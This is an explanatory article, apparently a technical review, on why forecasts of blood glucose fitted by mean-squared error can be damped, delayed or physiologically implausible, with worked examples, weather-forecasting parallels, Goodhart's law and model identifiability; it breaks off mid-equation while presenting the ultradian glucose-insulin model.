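# How lower mean-squared error can yield physiologically implausible clinical forecasts

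## Forecasting a patient's physiology and scoring it by squared error

A clinical forecast predicts how a quantity in a patient's body, such as blood glucose after a meal or blood pressure after a drug, will change over the coming minutes, hours or days. Clinicians make these predictions informally when they choose a treatment for its expected effect. Computer models make them from the patient's recorded measurements and treatments. Researchers usually fit and rank these models by mean-squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between forecast and measurement. A lower MSE means that the forecasts are closer to the measurements overall, but they can still describe changes that a living body could not produce, and minimizing MSE sometimes favors such forecasts.

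Researchers have measured this failure in forecasts of blood glucose, in two rather different settings.

One is intensive care, where many patients receive nutrition continuously through a feeding tube. Staff give insulin to keep glucose within a target range, following the same flowchart for every patient. The flowchart works only moderately well. *Interpretable Forecasting of Physiology in the ICU Using Constrained Data Assimilation* (Albers, Sirlanci and colleagues, 2023) reports that as many as 90% of patients receive insulin that they would not need outside intensive care, and that 20% have an episode of low glucose that calls for emergency glucose. To be useful, a forecast has to become accurate within the first day. Staff measure glucose at most about once an hour, so the forecast has to reach that accuracy with fewer than 24 readings, and ideally with eight.

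The other setting is type 1 diabetes, in which the immune system destroys the pancreatic cells that make insulin, so the person has to take insulin. Data are plentiful because many people wear a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor that reads glucose in the fluid under the skin every few minutes, and an insulin pump, which delivers a slow background flow (basal insulin) and larger single doses for meals or high readings (boluses). In automated insulin delivery, software adjusts the pump using the sensor's readings. *From Prediction to Practice* (Namazi and Shakeri, 2026) studies two uses for a glucose forecast: warning of low glucose early enough for the person to eat something, and helping to choose an insulin dose. By consensus, clinicians call glucose low when it is under 70 mg/dL and high when it is over 180. A severe low can quickly cause confusion, seizure, coma or death, while chronic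 high glucose damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves.

### Glucose, insulin and carbohydrate

Digestion turns carbohydrate into glucose, which enters the blood. Insulin lowers blood glucose mainly by helping muscle and fat take it up and by making the liver release less. In a person without diabetes, the pancreas secretes more insulin when blood glucose rises and less when it falls.

These responses are delayed, particularly the liver's response to insulin, and a feedback loop with a delay tends to overshoot. Glucose and insulin can therefore rise and fall in turn even when food arrives at a constant rate. These ultradian oscillations, which repeat several times a day, matter in intensive care because continuous tube feeding supplies food at a constant rate.

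In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas no longer regulates glucose, so the person or a pump has to do it with insulin that acts more slowly. *Sensitivity-driven Personalization of a Glucoregulatory Model for Digital Twin Therapeutics* (Escorihuela-Altaba, Naik and colleagues, 2026) describes the Hovorka model, a standard set of equations for glucose in type 1 diabetes. In this model, carbohydrate passes through two absorption compartments with a time constant of 40 minutes, and insulin passes through two compartments under the skin before it reaches the blood. Insulin then separately affects the movement of glucose between compartments of the body, its disposal, and the body's own glucose production. A meal and the bolus that covers it therefore act on different timescales, and a forecaster has to model both correctly.

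### States, parameters and data assimilation

A state is any quantity, measured or not, that changes over time in a model, such as glucose or plasma insulin. A parameter is a number that sets how a particular patient's model behaves. One example is insulin sensitivity, which determines how strongly a given amount of insulin acts. Two patients can have the same glucose and plasma insulin at 3 p.m. but different values at 4 p.m. because their parameters differ.

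The version of the Hovorka model that Escorihuela-Altaba and colleagues use has ten states, fifteen parameters, two inputs (insulin and carbohydrate) and one measured output (glucose). The model in the intensive-care study has fewer states but 21 parameters. It represents glucose, plasma insulin and insulin in the fluid between cells, but the hospital also measures only glucose. Hospitals practically never measure plasma insulin in intensive care.

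Both of these are mechanistic models, whose equations represent known processes and whose states and parameters have physiological names. Many recent forecasters are instead neural networks or other statistical models that learn directly from past records how glucose tends to change over time, and their internal numbers need not correspond to anything in the body. Researchers score both kinds by squared error, but a mechanistic model has more parts that can be checked for physiological mistakes.

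Data assimilation repeatedly updates a mechanistic model with a patient's measurements, in two steps, predict and correct. First the computer runs the model forward to the time of the next measurement. Then it compares predicted with measured glucose and corrects the estimate by a fraction of the difference: new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction). The factor *K*, known as the Kalman gain, is larger when the prediction is more uncertain relative to the measurement. If the model predicts 150 mg/dL, the meter reads 170 and *K* for glucose is 0.6, the corrected glucose is 162. The method also corrects unmeasured states, each with its own gain, based on how they vary with glucose; a reading higher than predicted might, for instance, lower the estimate of plasma insulin. It can update parameters in the same way, which personalizes the model. Albers, Levine and colleagues (2017),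 in *Personalized glucose forecasting for type 2 diabetes using data assimilation*, borrowed the technique from atmospheric physics and engineering and applied it to the few readings a day that people with type 2 diabetes collect themselves. The intensive-care study used a variant called the ensemble Kalman filter (EnKF), which runs many copies of the model at once, usually 50 in that study, and estimates the prediction's uncertainty from their spread.

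### Mean-squared error

Call the forecast minus the measurement the error, and write $e_1, e_2, \dots, e_n$ for the errors at *n* measurements. The definition is then

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{e_1^2 + e_2^2 + \cdots + e_n^2}{n}, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{MSE}}.$$

The square root turns squared units back into ordinary ones, so that RMSE (root-mean-squared error) reads in mg/dL like glucose itself. Three invented readings are enough to show the arithmetic:

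| Measured (mg/dL) | Forecast (mg/dL) | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 10 | 100 |
| 140 | 135 | −5 | 25 |
| 180 | 160 | −20 | 400 |

The squared errors add up to 525. Dividing by three gives an MSE of 175 and an RMSE of about 13.2 mg/dL, compared with an average absolute error of 11.7 mg/dL. The last reading contributes 76% of the total squared error. The same three pairs in any order give the same MSE, so it doesn't measure whether the forecast rose while the patient's glucose was rising.

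Squared error became the default for good reasons. It is smooth, so a training algorithm can always work out which small change to the model would reduce it, and the correction step of a Kalman filter is the solution to a squared-error problem. Squaring also gives large misses more weight, as *MetaboNet* (2026), which pools public datasets on type 1 diabetes, points out, and in glucose forecasting large misses are usually the dangerous ones. Jeffries, Wolff and colleagues (2026) add in *MetaboNet-Bench*, a public test for glucose forecasters, that RMSE and a related measure, the mean absolute relative difference, capture the size of errors better than correlation does. They trained two of their own networks on MSE and then ranked all their models partly on RMSE, so they used one quantity for both fitting and judging. At 30 minutes ahead, their best model reached an RMSE of 19.95 mg/dL, against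 21.97 for Gluformer, an earlier network designed for glucose.

A difference between two RMSEs is meaningful only if both were calculated the same way. *GlucoAgent* (2026) examines two published 30-minute RMSEs on OhioT1DM, a widely used dataset from people with type 1 diabetes, where one value is about half the other. The larger counts only the error at the thirtieth minute. The smaller covers all thirty minutes, including the first few, which are easy to predict. The two values also come from different sets of forecasts, so the difference between them doesn't show which forecaster is better.

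Even a carefully matched average can hide poor prediction of the events that matter most to a clinician. The nine patients in the intensive-care study had 1,978 glucose readings, and only 15 were below 70 mg/dL, so an error averaged over all the readings mostly reflects uneventful hours. Namazi and Shakeri make the same point about type 1 diabetes, where a model can have a low RMSE and still predict the important episodes poorly.

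MSE is still useful because a very high value is enough to reject a forecast. For one patient in the intensive-care study, the unconstrained filter had an MSE of 9,512 after 24 readings, or an RMSE of nearly 98 mg/dL, and no clinician could use a forecast with errors that large. For another patient, the MSE was 321, or an RMSE of about 18 mg/dL, which is not much above the error of the glucose measurement itself. Even an MSE that low leaves most of the physiology unchecked.

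### Proxy objectives and Goodhart's law

Clinicians want forecasts to improve treatment. Developers cannot compute that improvement from a file of old glucose readings, so they minimise MSE instead. This makes MSE a proxy objective, a measurable quantity optimised in place of the actual goal. In the intensive-care study, Albers and colleagues state that neither MSE nor correlation bears directly on clinical decisions, because neither reflects how a forecast affects those decisions.

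The standard warning about proxies comes from monetary policy. In the 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by steering measures of the money supply that had tracked it well, but those measures then stopped tracking it. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that a regular pattern in statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He has since called this "a throwaway line in a speech", in an interview reported in Radix UK's *Big data*. Most people know the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her paper on the auditing of British universities, and is quoted in *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in FORRT's glossary of open research.

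This slogan is too broad to diagnose anything. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. In the regressional variant, selecting for a high score on an imperfect proxy also selects for luck and irrelevant factors, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone (an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019)). In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes a system into a region where the proxy and the goal no longer correlate as they did in the ordinary cases that made the proxy look good. In the causal variant, the person pursuing the goal intervenes in a way that breaks the link between proxy and goal, like a teacher who raises test scores by altering them. In the adversarial variant, someone with different aims exploits the proxy, as people supposedly did in colonial India when they bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

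The adversarial variant hardly applies here, because nobody is trying to cheat a glucose forecaster, but the others do, at least loosely. A team that tries hundreds of settings on two dozen readings and keeps the lowest MSE has partly selected for luck. Minimizing error on such sparse data may also push a model to parameter values where a close fit no longer indicates sound physiology. And a clinic that starts dosing insulin by the forecast changes the relation between insulin and glucose that the forecaster learned from old records.

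El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where optimising the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal disagree by a very large amount. Over-optimisation can be harmful when extreme disagreements are common enough (a long-tailed distribution). Goodhart's law therefore does not imply that a lower MSE always means a worse forecast, and for glucose one has to examine the forecasts to find out.

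### Four kinds of implausibility

Physiological plausibility is a forecast's agreement with known physiology, which is a different requirement from accuracy. A gentle drift from 120 to 130 mg/dL is plausible but may still be wrong for a patient whose level is about to drop to 60. A forecast can be implausible in four ways, and squared error penalizes some of them more than others.

The crudest kind of implausible forecast puts a measured value out of range. For one patient in the intensive-care study, the unconstrained filter forecast glucose near zero for more than four days, while the staff's readings were ordinary. Squared error detects this immediately because the readings are so far from the forecast.

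Hidden states or parameters can also go out of range, and there may be no measurements to check them against. A model might estimate plasma insulin at several times what the patient's body could produce and still match every glucose reading around 150 mg/dL, because its insulin sensitivity is far too low and the two errors cancel. The glucose error would be small, but anyone who used the insulin estimate, or used the model to predict the effect of an extra dose, could be badly misled.

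A forecast can behave wrongly over time even when each of its values is unremarkable. Suppose a patient on constant tube feeding has glucose that swings between 130 and 170 mg/dL, while the model's forecast settles at a steady 150. The missing oscillation implies that the model has the underlying mechanism wrong, yet this mismatch can accompany a falling MSE, as it did in the intensive-care study. Squared error penalizes the flat forecast for missing the swings, but it can penalize a forecast that swings at the wrong times more heavily.

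The last kind is a wrong response to treatment. If the basal insulin in the model's input increases and all other inputs, including meals, stay the same, the predicted glucose should be lower. If it is higher, the forecaster predicts the effect of insulin in the wrong direction, a fault that Namazi and Shakeri found in several forecasters. An MSE computed on past records cannot test for this directly, because the records show glucose only under the insulin dose the patient actually received.

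## Why the lowest squared error can belong to a trajectory no patient follows

Squared error can favor a flat forecast over one that swings at the wrong times, even with unlimited data and flawless training. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is an average over all the futures the patient might have, and it may not resemble any of them.

### The conditional mean

Suppose a forecaster has to give one number, $f$, for a patient's glucose $Y$ half an hour from now, using the information $I$ at hand: past readings, insulin and meals. Many values of $Y$ are consistent with that information. Their probability-weighted average is the conditional mean, $m = E[Y \mid I]$. The error splits into two parts,

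$$Y - f = (Y - m) + (m - f),$$

and its square is $(Y-m)^2 + 2(Y-m)(m-f) + (m-f)^2$. Now average over the possible outcomes. The middle term drops out, because $m-f$ is a fixed number and $Y-m$ averages zero. That leaves

$$E[(Y-f)^2 \mid I] = \operatorname{Var}(Y \mid I) + (f-m)^2.$$

The first term is the variance of the outcomes around their conditional mean, which no forecast based on the same information can reduce. The second is the squared distance between the forecast and the conditional mean. It is zero only when $f = m$, so the conditional mean has the lowest expected squared error, whatever model produces it.

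Suppose a person with type 1 diabetes has taken a mealtime bolus and, judging from the records, there is an even chance that they then ate the meal. Their glucose will be about 180 mg/dL if they ate and 60 if they did not. A forecast of 120, the conditional mean, matches neither outcome and has an expected squared error of 3,600. A forecast of 60 would be exactly right half the time, yet its expected squared error is twice as high, at 7,200.

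The best forecast also varies less than glucose does. By the law of total variance,

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}(m) + E[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid I)],$$

so the forecasts lose exactly the part of the variance that the information cannot predict. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, prove this for weather maps, separately for large and small features. The loss grows with the forecast horizon. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives the limiting case for vector autoregression, a standard linear model in which each value depends on earlier values plus noise: very far ahead, the forecast with the lowest MSE is just the long-run mean of the process.

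Averaging preserves some kinds of plausibility, but it can erase shape and rhythm. If every possible trajectory stays between 40 and 400 mg/dL, so does their average, so checking the range of values will never reveal this loss. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) give a simple example of a signal that takes only the values −1, 0 and 1 and is observed through noise. The estimate with the lowest MSE can fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so it is usually a value that the signal never takes. They also used the estimator that minimizes MSE to remove noise from images of handwritten digits, and got blurred shapes, each an average of the digits that might have been there.

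### A two-hour rhythm

Take a patient on constant tube feeding whose glucose, in mg/dL, is

$$G(t) = 140 + 30\sin(\omega t + \varphi),$$

with a period of 120 minutes, so that $\omega = 2\pi/120$ per minute. Glucose swings between 110 and 170. The phase $\varphi$ determines when the peaks come.

A flat forecast of 140 misses by $30\sin(\omega t + \varphi)$. The square of a sine averages one half over a full cycle, so the MSE is 900/2 = 450.

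Now take a forecast with the right average, the right swing and the right period, but with a phase error $\delta$. The difference between two sine waves that are $\delta$ apart is itself a sine wave, with amplitude $2\sin(\delta/2)$. Its mean square is $2\sin^2(\delta/2)$, which equals $1-\cos\delta$, and therefore

$$\text{MSE} = 900\,(1-\cos\delta).$$

With a 120-minute period, each minute of mistiming is a phase error of three degrees.

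| Forecast | MSE | RMSE (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| Right shape, 10 minutes off | 121 | 11.0 |
| Right shape, 15 minutes off | 264 | 16.2 |
| Right shape, 20 minutes off | 450 | 21.2 |
| Right shape, 30 minutes off | 900 | 30.0 |
| Right shape, 60 minutes off | 1,800 | 42.4 |
| Flat at 140 | 450 | 21.2 |

When the timing error exceeds 20 minutes, or one sixth of the cycle, the flat line has the lower MSE. A forecast whose only error is that its peaks come half an hour late has twice the MSE of a forecast with no peaks.

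### The best amplitude when the timing is uncertain

A forecaster can also compromise by predicting a smaller swing. Let the forecast be a wave of amplitude $a$ at the best guess of the phase, with errors $\delta$ that are as likely to be early as late. Its expected MSE is

$$450 + \frac{a^2}{2} - 30\,a\,E[\cos\delta].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives $a = 30\,E[\cos\delta]$. The best amplitude is the true amplitude multiplied by the expected cosine of the phase error. This expected cosine is 1 when the timing is certain and 0 when every phase is equally likely. The following values assume normally distributed timing errors.

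| Standard deviation of timing error | Best amplitude (true value 30) | MSE at best amplitude | MSE at full amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 26.2 | 108 | 115 |
| 20 minutes | 17.3 | 300 | 380 |
| 30 minutes | 8.7 | 412 | 638 |
| 40 minutes | 3.3 | 444 | 800 |

At 20 minutes, the best forecast swings between about 123 and 157 mg/dL, while the patient's glucose still swings between 110 and 170. By 40 minutes, the forecast is almost flat.

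*Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) derives the same rule in more general terms. If a forecast has a correlation of $\rho$ with a target whose standard deviation is 1, the MSE is lowest when the forecast's standard deviation is $\rho$. In the glucose example, the correlation between the full-sized wave and the patient's wave is $E[\cos\delta]$.

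Averaging several forecasters has a similar effect. Suppose two models both predict the full rhythm, one 20 minutes early and the other 20 minutes late. Each has an MSE of 450. Their average peaks at the right time but has half the swing, and its MSE is 112.5. In general, the squared error of an average forecast equals the members' average squared error minus their variance around that average. *Which Model, For Which Variable?* (2026), which combines forecasters of intensive-care measurements, uses squared error partly because this identity does not hold for absolute error. Combining improved its forecasts at every horizon up to 24 steps ahead, although the gain fell by half or more over that range. The EnKF's forecast is also an average, taken over its copies of the model, so it can be flat even if every copy oscillates.

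### Where uncertainty about timing comes from

Sparse sampling is one source of uncertainty about when glucose peaks. Hourly readings sample a two-hour rhythm exactly twice per cycle. If the readings for the patient in the example alternate between 155 and 125 mg/dL, the peak could come 20 minutes before or 20 minutes after each high reading, since both timings produce the same values.

If both curves are equally likely, the conditional mean is their average, which swings only 15 mg/dL above and below 140 and peaks at the high readings. This damped curve passes through every reading, so its error on the recorded data is zero. Measured against the patient's glucose at all times, its MSE is 337.5. Picking one of the two realistic curves at random does worse, with an expected MSE of 675, because a wrong pick is mistimed by 40 minutes. If staff took readings every two hours, all the readings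 would be the same, and a flat line would fit them perfectly.

Hospital readings are less regular than this, which helps to separate the two curves, but measurement error and changes in the rhythm make them harder to tell apart. A small error in the period also accumulates. A model with a period of 126 minutes instead of 120 that starts exactly in step with the patient will be 60 degrees out after seven hours, at which point the flat line is as good. Huang, Botvinick-Greenhouse and Yang (2026), in *Data-Adaptive Learning of Dynamical Systems by Matching Transfer Operators and Invariant Measures*, describe a more severe version in chaotic systems, where tiny errors grow rapidly. Even a model with the right qualitative behavior can soon diverge from the observed trajectory, so they consider long-run pointwise agreement too strict a criterion.

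Wrongly recorded times have the same effect in outpatient data. *The Driver-Blindness Phenomenon* (2025) reports that meal times in diaries are often off by 15 to 30 minutes and that carbohydrate estimates can be wrong by 20 to 40%. A forecaster that timed the two-hour rhythm from a meal entry mistimed by that much would have an MSE between 264 and 900, so it might do better or worse than a flat line. People also leave out snacks and correction doses. The possible futures then spread widely and sometimes fall into separate groups, as in the example of the meal a person may or may not have eaten. The conditional mean can lie between those groups.

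### The double penalty in weather forecasting

Meteorologists call this problem the double penalty, and they knew about it long before neural networks were trained on weather data. If a forecast puts a storm in the wrong place, squared error penalizes it twice, once for missing the real storm and once for predicting a false one. A forecast with no storm is penalized only for the miss. In the glucose example, a rhythm that is 30 minutes off has an MSE of 900, with 450 from the swings it misses and 450 from the swings it adds.

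A given displacement or delay adds the most squared error when the feature is small or fast. Garg and colleagues calculate that a displacement of 50 km adds 1,600 times as much squared error for a thunderstorm-sized system as for a planetary wave of the same amplitude. Mistiming a daily glucose rhythm by 20 minutes adds an MSE of about 3, compared with 450 for the same mistake in a two-hour rhythm of the same size. A model fitted by squared error will therefore tend to keep slow trends and lose fast oscillations. Garg and colleagues estimate that leaving a feature out becomes the better choice when uncertainty about its position reaches roughly half a wavelength. For a fixed displacement, however, their formula gives a threshold of one sixth of a wavelength, which equals the 20-minute error in the two-hour glucose rhythm.

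Blurring a forecast can improve its MSE while making it less realistic, so forecasters have developed other scores. *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect* (2026) examines neighborhood scores, which are meant to reduce the effect of small displacements, and notes that it is unclear whether they all handle the double penalty equally well.

Neural networks trained on MSE to forecast weather have produced blurred forecasts. Subich and colleagues tracked the training of GraphCast, a global weather network. For temperature features about 400 km across, the size of the predicted variations relative to the real ones soon fell to match the correlation between the two, as the rule above predicts. In five-day forecasts, the finished network lost a quarter of the energy at wavelengths of about 1,250 km, and more at shorter ones. It placed Hurricane Ian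 within about 125 km of its true position but made the storm far too weak. The researchers then trained the same network further with a loss that scores the size of variations separately from their position. Its forecasts became realistic down to scales of about 160 km, and hurricanes regained realistic strength with no loss of accuracy in position. Garg and colleagues compared ten networks and found that all seven trained on MSE lost fine detail by day five, while the other three kept it. Two of those three were trained on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures both the accuracy and the spread of a set of forecasts. The third, a diffusion model, generates individual possible outcomes, but it added some spurious fine detail. The ten networks also differed in design and training data, so the GraphCast experiment is better evidence that the loss caused the blurring.

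### The trade-off between accuracy and realism

Blau and Michaeli proved that replacing MSE with a better measure of closeness cannot solve this problem in general. Their theorem concerns algorithms that restore damaged images, and it compares distortion with perceptual quality. Distortion is the average dissimilarity between a restored image and its original, for instance the MSE. Perceptual quality is measured by the distance between the probability distribution of restored images and that of real ones. If that distance is zero, even an ideal observer could only guess whether an image was real.

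For each permitted level of distortion, the theorem concerns the most realistic output that any algorithm could achieve. As the limit on distortion tightens, the best achievable realism stays the same or gets worse. The resulting curve is also convex, provided that the distance between distributions is convex in its second argument, as most common choices are. Realism therefore falls fastest over the last small gains in accuracy. The trade-off holds for any distortion measure, although it is milder for some than for others. The theorem applies when the damaged image does not determine the original exactly, just as a patient's records do not determine the future.

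The theorem describes only the best possible algorithms. A poor forecaster can become more accurate and more realistic at the same time, so a falling MSE does not by itself indicate lost realism. Accuracy and realism begin to conflict near the limit of what any algorithm can achieve, and Blau and Michaeli found this conflict there when they compared 16 algorithms for enlarging images. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes the theory's later extension to compression, where the number of available bits is a third constraint.

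Perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum MSE. An algorithm can achieve this by picking one outcome at random from those consistent with the data, in proportion to their probability. That is why picking one of the two glucose curves above gave an MSE of 675, exactly twice the minimum of 337.5. The increase can be much smaller. When the timing error has a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the full-sized wave at the best guess of the phase has an MSE of 380, against a minimum of 300. This raises the RMSE from 17.3 to 19.5 mg/dL but gives the forecast a realistic rhythm.

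Realism in this sense is a property of the whole collection of outputs, so a program that ignored the patient and returned another patient's record at random would score perfectly. Realism is therefore a weaker requirement than physiological plausibility.

### Delay and damping in clinical forecasters

Published evidence from glucose forecasting mostly concerns delay, which arises for much the same reason as damping. Until the readings show that glucose has turned, most of the futures consistent with those readings continue the old trend or drift back toward the average, and so does the forecast. In the crudest case, a forecaster repeats the last reading. Its 30-minute forecasts of the two-hour rhythm are always 30 minutes late, with an MSE of 900.

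Zghal, Cremona and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based blood glucose prediction in pediatric type 1 diabetes patients*, studied 84 insulin-pump users aged 12 to 17. They trained networks first on data from 380 adults, then on data from the young people, and finally on each individual's data. The mean RMSE for 30-minute forecasts was 19.61 mg/dL. In four of the most difficult cases, which they examined closely, the predicted curve mostly followed the sensor's with a slight delay, but it detected some episodes of low glucose late. One patient's RMSE was 26 mg/dL overall but 62 mg/dL over the 40 forecasts that put glucose in the target range when it was low.

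Overall RMSE was a poor guide to such errors. The patient with the highest RMSE, 35.7 mg/dL, had missed lows in about 1% of forecasts, while another with an RMSE of 23.1 mg/dL had them in almost 10%. Zghal and colleagues trace the delays to rapid falls, unreported carbohydrate, gaps in the sensor data and unusual events such as a correction bolus during low glucose. Missing information of this kind would delay forecasts from a model trained on any score, so squared error cannot fully explain the delays.

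Prendin, Streicher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a decision support system for post bariatric hypoglycaemia*, measured how much warning seven forecasters gave of low glucose in 47 people who have such episodes after gastric bypass surgery. Each forecaster raised an alarm when its predicted glucose fell below a set level. The researchers used separate data to tune that level and the horizon, which is how far ahead a forecaster predicts. A perfect forecaster would warn a full horizon ahead, and its best alarm level would be 54 mg/dL, the study's threshold for an episode. The real forecasters predicted 15 to 25 minutes ahead and gave a median warning of 10 minutes.

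The best alarm levels for the five neural and tree-based models were between 56 and 59 mg/dL, which suggests that their predictions did not fall far enough. The two linear models had levels of 42 and 52 mg/dL, so their predictions may have fallen too far. This evidence is indirect, because tuning the alarm levels also balanced missed episodes against false alarms. One of the linear models, which is continually refitted to the latest few readings, gave the best balance between these errors in the final test.

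Two other studies show similar patterns in plotted curves, without measuring them. In *Double-Layer Simplified Complex Interval Neural Network Stacking for Blood Glucose Prediction* (2025), a lag between predicted and actual glucose appeared in five patients as the horizon grew from 15 to 60 minutes. *OmniTFT* (2025) forecasts vital signs and laboratory results in intensive care. For fast-changing signs such as heart rate and blood pressure, its forecasts responded quickly to a sudden change, then gradually regressed after brief fluctuations. These were median forecasts, which minimize absolute error instead of squared error. Minimizing absolute error can still flatten a forecast. If the phase of the two-hour rhythm is completely unknown, the median at every moment is 140, the same as the mean.

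### When the conditional mean is enough

The conditional mean is the correct forecast when someone wants only the expected value. If a clinician wants to know a patient's average glucose over the next day, to judge whether the feeding rate is too high, a flat forecast of 140 is sufficient. The conditional mean is also enough when the harm from a decision grows with the square of the forecast error, or when the benefit of a treatment changes in direct proportion to glucose. In these cases, adding a realistic swing to the forecast would not help, and a swing at the wrong time could mislead. Blau and Michaeli note that accuracy may matter more than realism in medical imaging.

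Decisions about low glucose depend on whether glucose crosses a threshold. If the center of the example moves down to 95 mg/dL and everything else stays the same, the patient falls to 65 in every cycle and spends about 22 minutes of each two hours below 70. The flat forecast stays at 95. With a 20-minute standard deviation in timing, the best damped forecast reaches a low of about 78. Neither forecast would set off an alarm at 70, although their MSEs are the same as before.

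A probability for each moment helps, but it can still omit important information. If the phase is completely unknown, this patient's glucose has about a 19% chance of being below 70 at any given minute, but a 100% chance of falling below 70 at some point in the next two hours. Only a forecast of whole trajectories gives both probabilities, and a clinician deciding when to take the next reading needs the second.

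Other decisions require comparing risks. *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* (2026) ranks patients by their readiness to switch antibiotic treatment, using a model that predicts a distribution of possible measurements for each patient. Two patients with the same expected temperature may have very different chances of a fever, but a ranking based on the mean would treat them alike.

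Forecasting the conditional mean is hardest to defend for mechanistic models. Albers and colleagues accept that a flat forecast from a machine-learning system may be tolerable, though clinically uninformative. With a mechanistic model, however, fitting may achieve a low squared error by selecting parameters at which the feedback between glucose and insulin settles to a steady level. A clinician who then reads insulin secretion or sensitivity from those parameters gets values for a body that regulates glucose differently from the patient's.

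## Unmeasured states that the error score cannot see

MSE depends only on measured variables. In the intensive-care study, Albers and colleagues represent this with a matrix, *H*, that selects only glucose from the model's states. Two versions of a patient that produce the same glucose curve therefore have the same MSE, even if one has five times as much insulin in the blood as the other.

### Identifiability

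A model is identifiable if the data are consistent with only one set of states and parameters. *Offline and online data assimilation for real-time blood glucose forecasting* (2017), a paper on type 2 diabetes, distinguishes two ways in which this can fail. A model is structurally unidentifiable if infinitely many combinations of parameters produce identical output, so even perfect, continuous glucose readings could not determine which combination is correct. A model is practically unidentifiable if different combinations produce different output, but the differences are too small to detect in the available data. More frequent or more precise readings may solve that problem.

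A single multiplication illustrates the structural kind. Suppose insulin lowers a patient's glucose at a rate of *S* × *I*, where *I* is the insulin level in arbitrary units and *S* is insulin sensitivity, in mg/dL per hour per unit. Glucose readings reveal the product, but many pairs of *S* and *I* give the same product.

| | Sensitive patient | Resistant patient |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity *S* | 0.5 | 0.1 |
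| Insulin level *I* | 20 | 100 |
| Rate of fall now (mg/dL per hour) | 10 | 10 |
| Rate after adding 20 units | 20 | 12 |
| Units to add for a rate of 20 | 20 | 100 |

Both pairs fit the past equally well, and they forecast the future equally well as long as insulin stays the same. Their forecasts differ once the dose changes. If a clinician wants glucose to fall by 20 mg/dL per hour and the model uses the resistant pair, the clinician will add 100 units. If the patient is actually sensitive, glucose will fall by 60 mg/dL per hour. Starting from 150 mg/dL, with nothing else changing, it would reach 90 after one hour and 30 after two, which is a medical emergency. If the model instead uses the sensitive pair for a resistant patient, the clinician will add only 20 units, and glucose will fall by 12 mg/dL per hour instead of 20. This mistake is less dangerous, but it keeps glucose high for longer.

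A known dose can distinguish the two pairs, because the rate rises to 20 in one case and 12 in the other. This works only if the readings are close enough together to show the response and other influences on glucose stay fairly steady.

### The same ambiguity in a feedback model

Real insulin levels respond to glucose, which might seem to remove the ambiguity. Bolie's model of glucose regulation, one of the simplest, shows that it does not. *Framing structural identifiability in terms of parameter symmetries* (2024) writes it as

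$$\frac{dG}{dt} = u + p_1 G - p_2 I, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = p_3 I + p_4 G, \qquad y = \frac{G}{V_p}.$$

Here *u* is incoming glucose, *G* and *I* are glucose and insulin, and *y* is the glucose reading. The parameter $p_2$ sets how strongly insulin lowers glucose, and $p_4$ sets how strongly glucose raises insulin. Eliminating *I* leaves one equation for the reading:

$$y'' = (p_1+p_3)\,y' - (p_1p_3 + p_2p_4)\,y + \frac{u' - p_3u}{V_p}.$$

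Glucose depends on $p_2$ and $p_4$ only through their product. If $p_4$ doubles and $p_2$ halves, the model has twice as much insulin at every moment, each unit has half the effect, and glucose does not change. *Framing local structural identifiability and observability in terms of parameter-state symmetries* (2026) shows that this rescaling is the model's only ambiguity when the glucose input varies over time. Glucose readings then determine $p_1$, $p_3$ and $V_p$.

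Whether glucose readings can determine the model's parameters depends on the experiment. *Dynamical compensation and structural identifiability* (2017) reports that when glucose arrives as one sudden injection, glucose readings alone determine none of the five parameters. Measuring insulin as well makes all five identifiable. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are treated as known, glucose readings alone determine the other three.

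An unidentifiable parameter does not always corrupt the estimate of a hidden state. *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018) examines a model that includes the insulin-producing cells of the pancreas, and finds that measurements of its other variables cannot determine insulin. However, if a modeler replaces one parameter with two that always act together, no data can separate the two, but this alone may not prevent insulin from being recovered. Whether an unidentifiable parameter matters therefore depends on which quantity a clinician intends to use.

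Practical identifiability depends on the recorded data, and researchers commonly check it with a profile likelihood. They fix one parameter at a series of values, refit the others each time, and see how much the fit worsens. If it hardly worsens, the other parameters can compensate and the data do not determine the fixed one. *Low-Order Nonlinear Animal Model of Glucose Dynamics* (2020) applies this check to animal experiments with insulin and glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. Glucose readings were not enough to separate the rates at which insulin removed glucose in different parts of the body. One parameter of the glucagon response was unidentifiable in only one experiment, where the animal had responded weakly.

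### The ultradian model

The intensive-care study used a larger model, which Sturis, Polonsky and colleagues published in 1991 to explain the slow rhythm of glucose and insulin. Its three physiological states are plasma insulin $I_p$, interstitial insulin $I_i$ (insulin in the fluid between cells) and glucose $G$. Three more states, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, form a delay. The physiological states are total amounts, so dividing each by its volume gives a concentration. The difference in insulin concentration between the plasma and the interstitial fluid drives a net flow from plasma to fluid, $J = E\,(I_p/V_p - I_i/V_i)$.

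$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{dI_p}{dt} &= f_1(G) - J - \frac{I_p}{t_p} \\
\frac{dI_i}{dt} &= J - \frac{I_i}{t_i} \\
\frac{dG}{dt} &= I_G(t) + f_4(h_3) - f_3(I_i)\,G - f_2(G) \\
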